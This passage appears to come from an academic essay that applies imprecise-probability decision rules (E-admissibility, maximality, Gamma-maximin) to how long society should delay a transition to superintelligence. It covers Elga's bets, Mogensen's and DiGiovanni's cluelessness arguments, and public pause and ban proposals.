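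| Default | Official's delay (α from 0.05 to 0.3) | Delay in the two-world example |
|---|---|---|
| No transition yet | 33 years | 74 years |
| Transition unless someone stops it | 11.4 years | 0 |
| A date already announced | that date, if it is from 11.4 to 33 years | that date, if it is no more than 74 years |

If waiting is the default, the society waits for as long as any distribution favours waiting. If developers will go ahead unless someone stops them, the society stops them only while every distribution favours waiting. Whoever sets the default therefore also determines the date, to within the permitted range. Inertia can even protect an announced date that is not optimal under any distribution. In the two-world example, it would protect an existing five-year plan, because no other date is better at every weight.

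The official could also use the number she would give if forced to guess. A guess of α = 0.1 leads to a delay of 23 years. Unlike a coin toss, a guess about α can also guide her later decisions. A hunch about the date itself is less useful. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that an intuition in favour of an option is only a claim that there are decisive reasons for it, so it adds nothing to those reasons. If the official feels that 20 years is right and cannot say why, she is picking. Few people can guess probabilities precisely enough for the two-world example, where a guess of 0.40 for the probability of H means waiting 74 years and a guess of 0.45 means going at once.

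A group can choose a delay by an agreed procedure. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions in advance to make later decisions less burdensome and less prone to error. Suppose an assembly votes on dates in the two-world example, and each member follows one distribution in the credal set. A five-year delay cannot win a majority against both going at once and waiting 74 years, because the first win requires most members to put the probability of H below 0.235 and the second requires most to put it above 0.618. Averaging the members' favourite dates would not rule out such a compromise, because it would split the difference between the extremes.

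### When several actors may go ahead

Suppose five governments have the official's evidence and each can make the transition alone. Each may name any delay from 11.4 to 33 years, but the earliest date takes effect for everyone. If each government picks at random, with equal chances across the range, the transition comes after 15 years on average, or about 13 with ten governments. The resulting date is still permissible, but it will usually be near the start of the range even though nothing in the evidence favours early dates.

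The effect is much larger in the two-world example. If five governments each toss a fair coin between going at once and waiting 74 years, the chance that all five wait is only 1 in 32. Separate draws would match the earlier lottery only if each government went at once with a probability of about 0.15. The governments would do better to hold a single draw and agree to follow the result.

A government that expects a rival to start the transition in year 5 can't wait 74 years. The longest delay it can choose is five years, which becomes E-admissible because it beats starting at once when the probability of H is below 0.235. The 74-year wait is an option only for governments that can restrain each other.

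### Elga's two bets

Picking is harder to defend when an agent does it more than once. Elga uses this to argue that perfectly rational agents must have precise probabilities. He imagines an agent who is offered two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

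The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and will not change its opinion about rain in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. Refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains.

An agent with a precise probability of rain satisfies this premise automatically. Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 0.6, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4, so at least one of them is worth taking at every probability. But suppose the agent's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Refusing A is best at 0.8 and refusing B is best at 0.1. If the agent treats the two offers as separate decisions, E-admissibility permits both refusals.

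Elga concludes that credal sets are incompatible with perfect rationality. He does not claim that the evidence always determines a single probability, and his argument allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different precise probabilities.

He also admits that he has no further argument for his main premise and can only invite readers to imagine an agent who turns down both bets. Levi had already accepted this consequence in a similar case. He thinks an agent need not follow the same distribution in both decisions, and that requiring this would make the agent's probability judgments too rigid over time.

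### Can an earlier choice constrain a later one?

A defender of credal sets who shares Elga's intuition needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves each bet optional when it is offered alone. Elga considers three:

- **Narrowing.** An agent that refuses A drops every probability below 0.6 from its credal set, and so accepts B.
- **Planning.** An agent that refuses A forms a plan to accept B, and keeps to it.
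- **Judging sequences.** Each refusal is rational taken alone, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

Elga rejects narrowing because it makes beliefs depend on actions. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, or of dry weather by putting on the jacket, although neither choice is evidence about the weather.

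Elga argues against the other two rules with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is offered only B. Accepting B has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga thinks the same choices must be rational in both. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of *resolute choice*, the view that a rational agent must sometimes keep to its plan even when it would now prefer something else, reply that agents who keep their plans can satisfy more of their desires.

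Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, asks what happens if the agent foresees its own later choice. An agent that uses Gamma-maximin with the same range, 0.1 to 0.8, would refuse B if it had refused A, because B's worst expected value is −$7.50, and it would end up with nothing. If it had accepted A, it would also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst expected value of −$5. The agent foresees this and accepts both.

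Chandler proves that an agent using Gamma-maximin always accepts at least one bet if it knows its own opinions, remembers what it did, and is certain that it will choose rationally later and that its opinion about rain will not change. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not work against this rule. But Chandler also shows that E-admissibility and maximality can permit even an agent that meets these conditions to refuse both bets.

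Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend credal sets against Elga, arguing that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Other replies question how bad the loss is. Besides the earlier point that a rule may do badly in one sequence and well in others, Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, lists these:

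- E-admissibility and maximality only permit the poor sequence. A theory that required it would be worse.
- A loss spread over an agent's earlier and later selves may not show that either self was irrational.

These replies are weaker when the decision is about delay. A society that waits faces the same decision again every year, so a sequence of choices is the normal case. Different governments may well decide in different years, and perhaps none of them is irrational, but their citizens bear the risk of the whole sequence.

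### Yearly picking in the progress example

In the progress example, picking again each year does no harm. The background hazard is known, so surviving another year is no evidence about α. If the official learns nothing else about α, her credal set stays the same. Until 11.4 years have passed, every distribution favours waiting, so she has to wait. From then until year 33, some distributions favour going and others favour waiting, so she may do either. After 33 years, every distribution favours going. Whatever she picks each year, she cannot end up with a date outside the range that was permissible at the start.

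She may even follow different distributions in different years. Suppose she waits in year 15 because progress may be slow, and goes in year 20 because progress may be fast. These reasons conflict, but the resulting 20-year delay is best if α is about 0.128, so it was permissible from the start.

The same is true whenever λ is known and the credal set is convex. If the official is still waiting just before some date, she has been able to follow a distribution whose value curve peaks on that date or later. If she then goes, she is following one whose curve peaks on that date or earlier. Because the permitted range has no gaps, some distribution in the set has a curve that peaks on exactly that date.

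How she picks each year still affects the date. If she tosses a fair coin every year from year 12, she has a 50 percent chance of going in year 12 and a 75 percent chance of having gone by year 13. The chance that she waits until year 20 or later is 1 in 256. If she drew one date at random from years 12 to 33, that chance would be 64 percent. An official who wants to give every date the same chance should therefore draw once, at the beginning.

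### A five-year delay in the two-world example

In the two-world example, picking again each year can lead to a delay that was not optimal at the start for any probability of H. That probability can be anything from 0 to 1. In year 0, the society may wait, because a 74-year wait is best if the probability is below 0.441. Suppose it waits and survives to year 5.

Five years of survival are evidence for S, since most societies in H would not have lasted that long. This evidence lowers every probability of H between 0 and 1, but the credal set still runs from 0 to 1. Going now is best if the current probability of H is above 0.374, and the set includes such probabilities, so the society may go in year 5.

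| Option | Chance in H | Chance in S |
|---|---|---|
| *Judged in year 0* | | |
| Go at once | 90% | 20% |
| Go in year 5 | 33% | 38% |
| Wait 74 years | almost 0 | 91% |
| Lottery between 0 and 74 years | 51% | 51% |
| *Judged in year 5, after surviving* | | |
| Go now | 90% | 38% |
| Wait 69 more years | almost 0 | 91% |

Each decision was permissible, but together they amount to a five-year delay, which is far worse than the lottery in both worlds. Waiting in year 0 was best only if the original probability was below 0.441, but a current probability of 0.374 in year 5 corresponds to an original probability of 0.618, so no original probability makes both decisions best.

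The society could stop in any year up to year 74, not just year 5, so picking again each year allows all the compromise delays that E-admissibility ruled out at the start.

The result can be even worse if the credal set is narrower. Suppose the probability of H initially ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. Going at once is better than a five-year delay under every distribution in the set, by between 5 and 49 percentage points, so even maximality forbids a five-year delay, but yearly picking still permits it. In year 0, the society may wait, because waiting 74 years is best if the probability of H is 0.3. After five years of survival, the range has fallen to about 0.14 to 0.77, which includes probabilities above 0.374, so the society may go.

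In one respect this is worse than refusing Elga's bets. As Chandler observes, Elga's agent never gets to choose between accepting both bets and refusing both. The society could simply have gone in year 0, which every distribution in its credal set ranked above the delay it ended up with. (In another respect it is less bad, because a five-year delay does turn out better than going at once if the world is S.)

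A society could get into this position without anyone being careless. One majority might think H unlikely and vote to wait, and five years later a new majority with the same evidence might think H likely and vote to go. Tossing a fair coin every year to decide whether to go, starting in year 0, has a similar effect. The society's chance of coming through is then 76 percent in H and 24 percent in S. A single draw with an 85 percent chance of going at once gives it a slightly higher chance in H and a 31 percent chance in S.

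Judged from year 5, though, going looks reasonable. The society has already survived the dangerous years, and it now has a 90 percent chance in H and a 38 percent chance in S. If the society made a mistake, it was starting a wait that it would not finish.

Whether a decision-maker can avoid this mistake depends on how far ahead it looks. Kikuti and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A *myopic* one makes each choice without regard to its later choices, and can end up with the five-year delay. A *resolute* one compares complete plans at the beginning and carries out the one it selects, so it goes at once or waits 74 years. A *consequentialist* one decides at each point by considering only what can still happen, including what it expects to do later.

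Suppose a consequentialist society foresees that, if it waits, it will go in year 5. In year 0 it is then choosing between going at once and a five-year delay. The delay is better only if the probability of H is below 0.235. A society whose probabilities for H range from 0.3 to 0.9 must therefore go at once, but one whose probabilities range from 0 to 1 may still wait. Foresight therefore prevents the worst result, but not every compromise. It also requires the society to predict its own picks, which is difficult when it has no reason to pick one way or the other.

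### Strategies that follow different distributions

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study a related problem in which an agent does not know which decision it will face. A *picking strategy* specifies in advance which option the agent will take in each possible decision. They ask which strategies a decision rule permits when the agent also uses that rule to choose among strategies.

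In one of their examples, the agent will face one of two equally likely decisions about a proposition X. Each offers a choice between £10 for sure and a bet, which pays £20 if X is false in the first decision and £20 if X is true in the second. Suppose the credal set contains only two probabilities for X, 0.3 and 0.7. Taking the £10 is E-admissible in each decision, because it is best at 0.7 in the first and at 0.3 in the second. But the strategy of taking the £10 in both is worth £10 at either probability, and another strategy is always worth £12. At 0.7, that strategy is to take the £10 in the first decision and the bet in the second, and at 0.3 it is the reverse. Taking the £10 in both is therefore not an E-admissible strategy.

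Pettigrew and colleagues prove that, for agents who think that which decision they face is no evidence about the world, a strategy is E-admissible only if a single distribution in the credal set makes its picks best in every decision the agent might face, apart from decisions with zero probability. A strategy that follows one distribution in some decisions and a conflicting one in others is usually not E-admissible, even though each of its picks is. The same result holds for maximality under stronger assumptions, including that the agent has precise probabilities for which decision it will face.

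When applied to whole strategies, gamma-maximin can reject the only strategy made up of the options it selects in each choice separately. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of the two choices about Ellsberg's urn, with prizes of £10 and an extra £1 for taking an option with unknown odds. Gamma-maximin selects the known odds in each choice, a strategy worth £5 on average whatever colour the ball is. Taking the unknown odds in each choice is worth £6, so gamma-maximin selects that strategy when the two are compared.

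Picking at random often fails the test too. In an example from Pettigrew's lecture, an agent will be offered a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, at a price it does not yet know. Suppose that any price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and that the player's probability of winning is between 0.1 and 0.8. An agent that tosses a coin whenever both accepting and refusing are permissible will sometimes pay £7 for the bet and sometimes refuse it at £2. Under every distribution in the set, it makes 61 pence less on average than an agent that accepts at any price below £4.50.

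The harm comes from tossing again each year, so this is no objection to a single lottery between going at once and waiting 74 years. If an agent knows which decision it faces, has a convex credal set, and has only two options, both E-admissible, then some distribution in the set ranks them equally, and by that distribution randomizing between them is as good as taking either. In the two-world example, going at once and waiting 74 years tie for best among all delays when the probability of H is 0.441, so the lottery between them is E-admissible even when every other delay is available.

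Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent who will face only one of several decisions may have no reason to coordinate its picks across them. This doubt applies much less to a society that is waiting, because it faces each year's decision only if it waited in every earlier year, and its picks together determine a single date for the transition.

### What commitment repairs, and what it costs

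A society can avoid these problems by picking a distribution instead of a date and following it from year to year. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4 for H, and so waits. Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 0.20 after five years of survival and to 0.08 after ten. Survival strengthens the case for waiting, so the society has no reason to stop waiting before year 74. If it had started with a probability of 0.5, it would have made the transition at once. Either way, the date is optimal under the distribution the society picked, so the date cannot be nowhere-optimal.

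The society need not narrow its set to a single distribution. If it waits in year 0, it could set aside only the probabilities above 0.441, which favoured going. After five years of survival, the remaining probabilities range from 0 to 0.23, all below 0.374, so the society must keep waiting. This is Elga's narrowing rule, but his poncho objection applies only if the society changes its beliefs. It can still regard H as entirely possible while using the smaller set to make decisions.

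The drawback is that the society now acts as though it had opinions its evidence does not support. Elga makes a similar complaint about a rule that evaluates every bet by the midpoint of the agent's range. For someone whose probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the rule makes a $100 bet on rain worth exactly $45, and Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to determine a probability could determine a price. A society that picks its distribution can answer that the evidence did not determine its choice, since another society with the same evidence could have picked differently. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how far this position is from the view that rational people must have precise probabilities but may choose among several. They answer that an agent with a credal set still regards the options as incomparable. Its reasons for acting differ from those of an agent with precise probabilities,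 even if nobody could tell from its behaviour.

Committing to a plan, for example through a treaty that sets the date, also prevents the society from drifting into a compromise and makes the lottery between 0 and 74 years possible. But a society committed to a 74-year wait must turn down the transition every year, even though its full credal set would permit it to go. Its members may ask, as Sally might, why an earlier generation's pick should bind them when it was not based on any reason. The best answer is that a long wait is worth starting only if later generations will finish it, though this may not persuade a generation that has already survived the early years. Kikuti and colleagues also point out that an agent with limited resources cannot compare every possible strategy in advance. A society can compare 75 dates, but the number of strategies could become too large if the plan has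 to specify a response to every possible test result.

A society that cannot commit its successors should consider their likely picks before it starts to wait. Suppose the government of the day has a one in ten chance of ending the wait and going ahead in each later year. Starting to wait then gives a 28 percent chance in H and a 46 percent chance in S. This is better than going at once only if the probability of H is below 0.30, whereas a wait certain to last 74 years is better if that probability is below 0.441.

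## Whether a permitted range guides a decision

The official who may pick any date from 11.4 to 33 years away has some guidance, because she knows not to go at once or wait longer than 33 years. But the progress example treats the background hazard and the starting risk as known, and her range also assumes that α is at least 0.05. If she allows for more uncertainty about these quantities, the range grows quickly.

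| What she cannot rule out | Permitted delays |
|---|---|
| α from 0.05 to 0.3, with λ = 0.002 and r₀ = 0.2 | 11.4 to 33 years |
| The same, but with λ from 0.0004 to 0.01 | 3.6 to 64.5 years |
| The same, and r₀ from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 to 83 years |
| The same, and α from 0.005 to 0.3 | 0 to 382 years |

None of these steps is extreme, since the hazard varies by a factor of five in each direction and the starting risks span a narrower range than the 1 to 99 percent in Bostrom's model with tests. If she also cannot rule out a background hazard of zero, even the longest available delay is permitted, because with no background hazard waiting does no harm and always adds a little safety.

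A serious objection to using credal sets for such a decision is that a set as wide as the evidence requires permits almost every delay, so the official is no better off than before she did the calculation. A narrower set would give her guidance, but to use one she would have to assume knowledge that nobody has.

### Mogensen's argument about charity

Mogensen reaches a similar result about donations. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and saves a child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. It seems obvious that a donor who wants to do the most good should prefer the first. Mogensen's argument against this has four premises:

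1. Such a donor must count all the consequences of a donation, and almost all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that the donor should have a credal set instead of a single distribution.
3. Maximality is plausible enough as a rule for credal sets that nobody can dismiss it.
4. The set should be wide enough that at least one distribution in it favours Make-A-Wish.

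If all four are true, maximality does not require the donor to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

To support the fourth premise, Mogensen points out that saving children may increase the population, or reduce it because parents then have fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment but may also produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. On some estimates of how many people could live in the future, changing that risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would matter more than the lives saved directly.

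Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the fourth premise, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide a credal set should be. One proposal is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce objects that this set is too wide for a coin drawn at random from an evenly balanced mix of biased coins. The probability in that case is exactly one half, as in Levi's tennis case. Mogensen therefore relies on intuition and thinks the burden of proof is on those who reject it. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

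The result also depends on the decision rule. Suppose Make-A-Wish does better than bed nets under one distribution because bed nets are expected to lead to harmful population growth. Paying for family planning would presumably do better still under that distribution. If, under each distribution, some alternative of this kind is better than Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, though maximality may permit it. Mogensen is unsure that good enough alternatives exist, since many sensible projects have failed or done harm.

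The choice of rule mattered in the same way in the two-world example, where E-admissibility permitted only two delays even with no limits on the probability of H. So a wide credal set does not always produce a wide range of permitted delays. But in the table above, each permitted delay is best for some combination of λ, α and r₀, so E-admissibility narrows the official's choice no further than maximality does.

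### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a more general argument that he first published in 2025. It starts from what he calls unawareness. People can describe many possible outcomes only in vague outline, and there are others that they have not thought of at all. The argument has three premises:

- **Normative.** To justify preferring one action to another by its total consequences, a person needs grounds to "expect" that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
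- **Conceptual.** If a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds for expecting one value to be higher than the other, or for expecting the two to be equal. They should not force themselves to give a precise value or a best guess.
- **Empirical.** People's understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

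DiGiovanni gives the example of deciding whether to work towards a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it might come too early, when existing systems are too different from the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. Computing power and new methods might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. Cautious developers might obey while reckless ones caught up. Someone who has weighed all this may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. If forced, they might answer "reduce", but the guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni represents this state with a range of probabilities, from 0.45 to 0.65, that a pause would help. A little more evidence in favour of pausing would move both ends of the range up slightly without settling the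 question.

In Binder's model, this amounts to doubting that α is positive. If preparation could make the transition more dangerous, the best delay under some distributions is zero, no matter how high the starting risk is.

One reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, so a person can decide based on the effects they know about. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger is no reason to think they are exactly equal. Discovering a new consideration should also change a person's view of what else they may have missed, so the unknown effects would no longer balance exactly even if they had before.

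But the official can rule out going at once without knowing the exact balance. Suppose α is between 0.05 and 0.3, and she worries that waiting might make a later success less valuable, perhaps because emergency powers adopted during the pause would outlast it. At the slowest rate, the best wait gives a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for going at once. Going at once is then better only if waiting reduces the value of success by more than 11 percent. If she is confident that the omitted effects are smaller than that, she can know little else about them and still decide to wait.

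This fits DiGiovanni's answer to another critic, who points out that people face unawareness in everyday decisions too. He says two options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. An official concerned with the next few decades might reasonably believe that the omitted effects are worth less than a tenth of a success, but one who counts everything that will ever happen has much less reason to. The empirical premise is therefore more plausible for someone with very far-reaching values than for someone who only wants the people around her to survive the transition.

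### What a range rules out

If the official can defend limits of 0.05 and 0.3 for α, and the other figures in the progress example, she has useful advice. An 11.4-year delay is better than going at once by at least 6.7 percentage points at every rate in that range, and by 17 points at the fastest rate. A 33-year delay is better than a 60-year one by at least two points. Anyone who wants her to go now or to wait 60 years must dispute her figures or her values.

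Going at once remains ruled out even if her uncertainty about α increases substantially. If she lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.01, the range of permitted delays widens only to 11.4–39.8 years. But as the limit falls from about 0.009 to 0.008, the shortest permitted delay drops suddenly from 11.4 years to zero, so going at once becomes permitted.

Uncertainty about the other two quantities makes the permitted range less useful as a guide than uncertainty about α does. In the table at the start of this section, it makes going at once permissible even though the limits on α stay the same.

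Even the widest range in that table excludes some plans. Two plans with the same date can use the time before it differently, and if one makes safety progress faster without adding any danger, it is better under every distribution. So a society that cannot decide when to make the transition may still know that it should use the delay to improve safety. DiGiovanni would question even this, because he thinks a typical effort to make AI safer does good under some reasonable estimates of its effects and harm under others.

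Thornley's rule excludes only options that are best under no distribution in the credal set, so it does not shorten a range in which every delay is best under some distribution. Vinding's degrees of preference could still rank the delays in that range, but the ranking would depend on the boundaries of the credal set.

### Which question to study

The official can also use a permitted range to decide what she needs to find out. In the progress example with the full interval, α is between 0.005 and 0.3 and the range is 0 to 39.8 years. Lowering the upper limit on α to 0.1 or raising it to 1 does not change the range. But if she learns that α is at least 0.01, every delay shorter than 11.4 years becomes impermissible. To find out whether going at once can be best, she should study whether α exceeds 0.008 and ignore its upper limit.

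Research on α might shorten the range of permissible delays by a decade but hardly change the chance of survival. If α is 0.005, going at once gives a chance of survival only 0.7 percentage points higher than waiting 11.4 years. An official who planned to choose the 20-year delay, which has the least regret, could gain at most 1.3 points by learning α exactly.

In the two-world example, research is worth far more. If one year of research would reveal which world the society lives in, the society could then make the transition at once in H or continue waiting in S.

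| Plan | Chance in H | Chance in S |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 90% | 20% |
| Study for a year, then decide | 74% | 91% |
| Wait 74 years without studying | almost 0 | 91% |

When the probability of H is 0.441, research raises the chance of surviving from 51 to 83 percent. Research is never worse than waiting 74 years without it, and it is far better in H. Going at once is still best if the probability of H is above 0.81, because the year itself is dangerous in H. So the society may still go at once, but it no longer has a good reason to commit to a 74-year wait before trying to learn more.

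If several quantities are uncertain, learning one of them may not be enough. Suppose the official starts with the third row of the table at the beginning of this section, where the permitted range is 0 to 83 years.

| What she learns | Permitted delays |
|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0 to 48 years |
| r₀ = 0.2 | 3.6 to 64.5 years |
| λ = 0.002 | 5.2 to 51 years |

If she studies only the rate of safety progress and finds that it is 0.1, she still cannot tell whether to go at once. Learning the background hazard or the starting risk would have settled that. So before she pays for research, she should check whether any likely answer would change her decision while everything else remains uncertain. In DiGiovanni's pause example, research on the tractable questions could leave the main question as open as before.

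### When expected value does not decide

DiGiovanni says his argument applies only to impartial altruism and other values concerned with very distant consequences, so it does not make every choice pointless. A person can still act on a rule against dishonesty or a virtue such as compassion, because these do not depend on total consequences.

Some reasons of this kind could help the official. If she has promised a rival government that she will not go before year 15, she has a reason to wait until then whatever α is. Häggström's demand for broad public consent also applies whether or not she knows the rate of progress. But what many moral rules require depends on the quantities she is unsure about. A duty not to expose people to a serious risk of death favours waiting if preparation makes the transition safer and going if it does not. A duty to rescue the sick favours going early only if an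 early transition is likely to succeed. One commentator on DiGiovanni's argument objected that it undermines other moral theories as much as consequentialism. The objection is too strong for promises and consent, but it seems right for duties to protect people.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, tries to keep judging options by their consequences but with a different decision rule. It recommends choosing the option whose worst case is less severe. For the pause, this rule produces a tie. If development continues, developers may build and use a dangerous system before anyone notices what is wrong with it. If cautious developers pause, reckless ones may build and use such a system. The essay then suggests asking how far each worst case could be reduced by practical measures, such as testing and staged release without a pause,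 or agreements and safety rules during one. It leaves the answer to people in the industry.

The tie arises because the essay compares the worst outcomes, whereas Gamma-maximin compares the lowest expected values. The essay's suggestion is still useful because it directs effort towards making both options safer, but it does not determine whether a government should pause.

Another response is to act as if the argument were false. If it is true, nothing is better than anything else on impartial grounds, so a person loses nothing by assuming it is false. DiGiovanni replies that what people should do then depends on where the argument fails. If the mistake is to count consequences that nobody can assess, people should set those aside and probably work on nearer problems. If the mistake is to reject best guesses, people should make a best guess about everything, including the remote future.

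These two answers lead to very different transition dates. A society that sets aside the remote future has a reason to count only people now alive, as Bostrom does, and may wait only a few months, while one that makes a best guess about the whole future might choose a date decades later. An official who acts as if the argument were false still has no guidance on which of these societies to imitate.

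### Three public proposals

Several groups have published views on how long to wait before building superintelligence. The simple model shows what someone would have to believe and value for each view to be best.

For many parameter settings, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours moving quickly to a highly capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

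AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and openly instead of racing in secret. Its reasons include the dangers of losing control of AI, concentrated power and mass unemployment, and the time governments need to prepare.

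Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. The ban is therefore closer to waiting until the transition is safe than to never making it.

The next table compares the proposals as delays of 1, 10 and 100 years, with 100 years representing a ban without an end date. Each cell gives example assumptions that would make that delay best. The middle column uses a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and the last uses Bostrom's formula with a death rate of 2.5 percent a year.

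| Delay | Only humanity's survival counts | Only years of life of existing people count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% starting risk, α about 0.008 or 6.5 | 20% starting risk, α about 0.11 or 3.3 |
| 10 years | 20% starting risk, α about 0.009 or 0.36 | 53% starting risk, α = 0.1 |
| 100 years | 99% starting risk, α about 0.026 | more than 97% starting risk, almost no progress |

With these figures, a one-year pause is hard to justify on grounds of humanity's survival. Safety progress would have to be either so slow that waiting was barely worthwhile or so fast that it cut the risk more than 600-fold within the year. The pause is much easier to justify with Bostrom's values. If the starting risk is 20 percent, his formula never gives a wait of more than about 3.3 years at any constant rate of progress.

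Although that suggests a disagreement about values, different probabilities could produce the same short pause. Suppose someone who cares only about humanity's survival thinks each year of a pause carries a 2.5 percent chance that the agreement will collapse and lead to catastrophe. Their total hazard is then 2.7 percent a year, and with a 20 percent starting risk, no constant rate of progress justifies waiting more than about three years. They would agree with Bostrom about the date despite having quite different values.

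The ten-year delay is equally ambiguous. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival could support it if they put the starting risk at 20 percent and expected it to fall by about 30 percent a year, and so could someone with Bostrom's values who put the starting risk slightly above one half.

The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Bostrom about values, since it has a broader idea of what can go wrong. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, the purposes of the delay include sharing the benefits of AI and preventing a few people from gaining unprecedented power. If a dictatorship that everyone survives counts as a catastrophe, the starting risk is higher than the risk of extinction alone, and a longer wait may be best.

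Another part of the disagreement is about when safety work is most productive. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system, so he would reach that point quickly and pause there. The AI Futures Project wants to spread development over a decade or so. Evidence about how much researchers learn from more capable systems would bear on this question, even if the two sides never agreed on values.

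The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about probabilities. Bostrom says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, and mentions their idea that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. This idea suggests that safety progress would be very slow until the team is ready. Suppose, for example, that there is no progress for 40 years, after which α is 0.1.

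| Starting risk | Best delay if only years of life of existing people count | Best delay if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 63 years |
| 99% | 56 years | 79 years |

With a 20 percent starting risk, the two sets of values lead to launch dates 63 years apart. With a 99 percent risk, both lead to delays of more than half a century. Under Bostrom's valuation, the 56-year delay gives people now alive about 306 more years of life on average, compared with 14 for launching at once and 40 for never launching. So someone who shared his values could support a very long ban if they also accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger and this schedule of progress.

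If α is 0.1 from the start, even a 99 percent starting risk justifies a wait of only about 39 years for the sake of humanity's survival and 16 for the sake of the people now alive. A much longer ban is justified only if safety work is also slow, or at least slow to begin.

An official who is unsure about all of this may find that all these proposals are permitted. Suppose she cares only about humanity's survival and cannot rule out any starting risk from 20 to 99 percent, any hazard from 0.2 to 2.7 percent a year, or any α from 0.02 to 0.36. She is then permitted to choose any delay from zero to 119 years.

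But she can also use her range to see that learning the starting risk would help her most in choosing among the proposals. If she learned that it was 20 percent, the range would shrink to 0 to 39.8 years and a century-long ban would be impermissible; if it was 99 percent, the range would be 7.4 to 119 years and a one-year pause would be impermissible. Tests like those in Bostrom's last model could provide some of this evidence, but they require a system advanced enough to test, and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would forbid building one.
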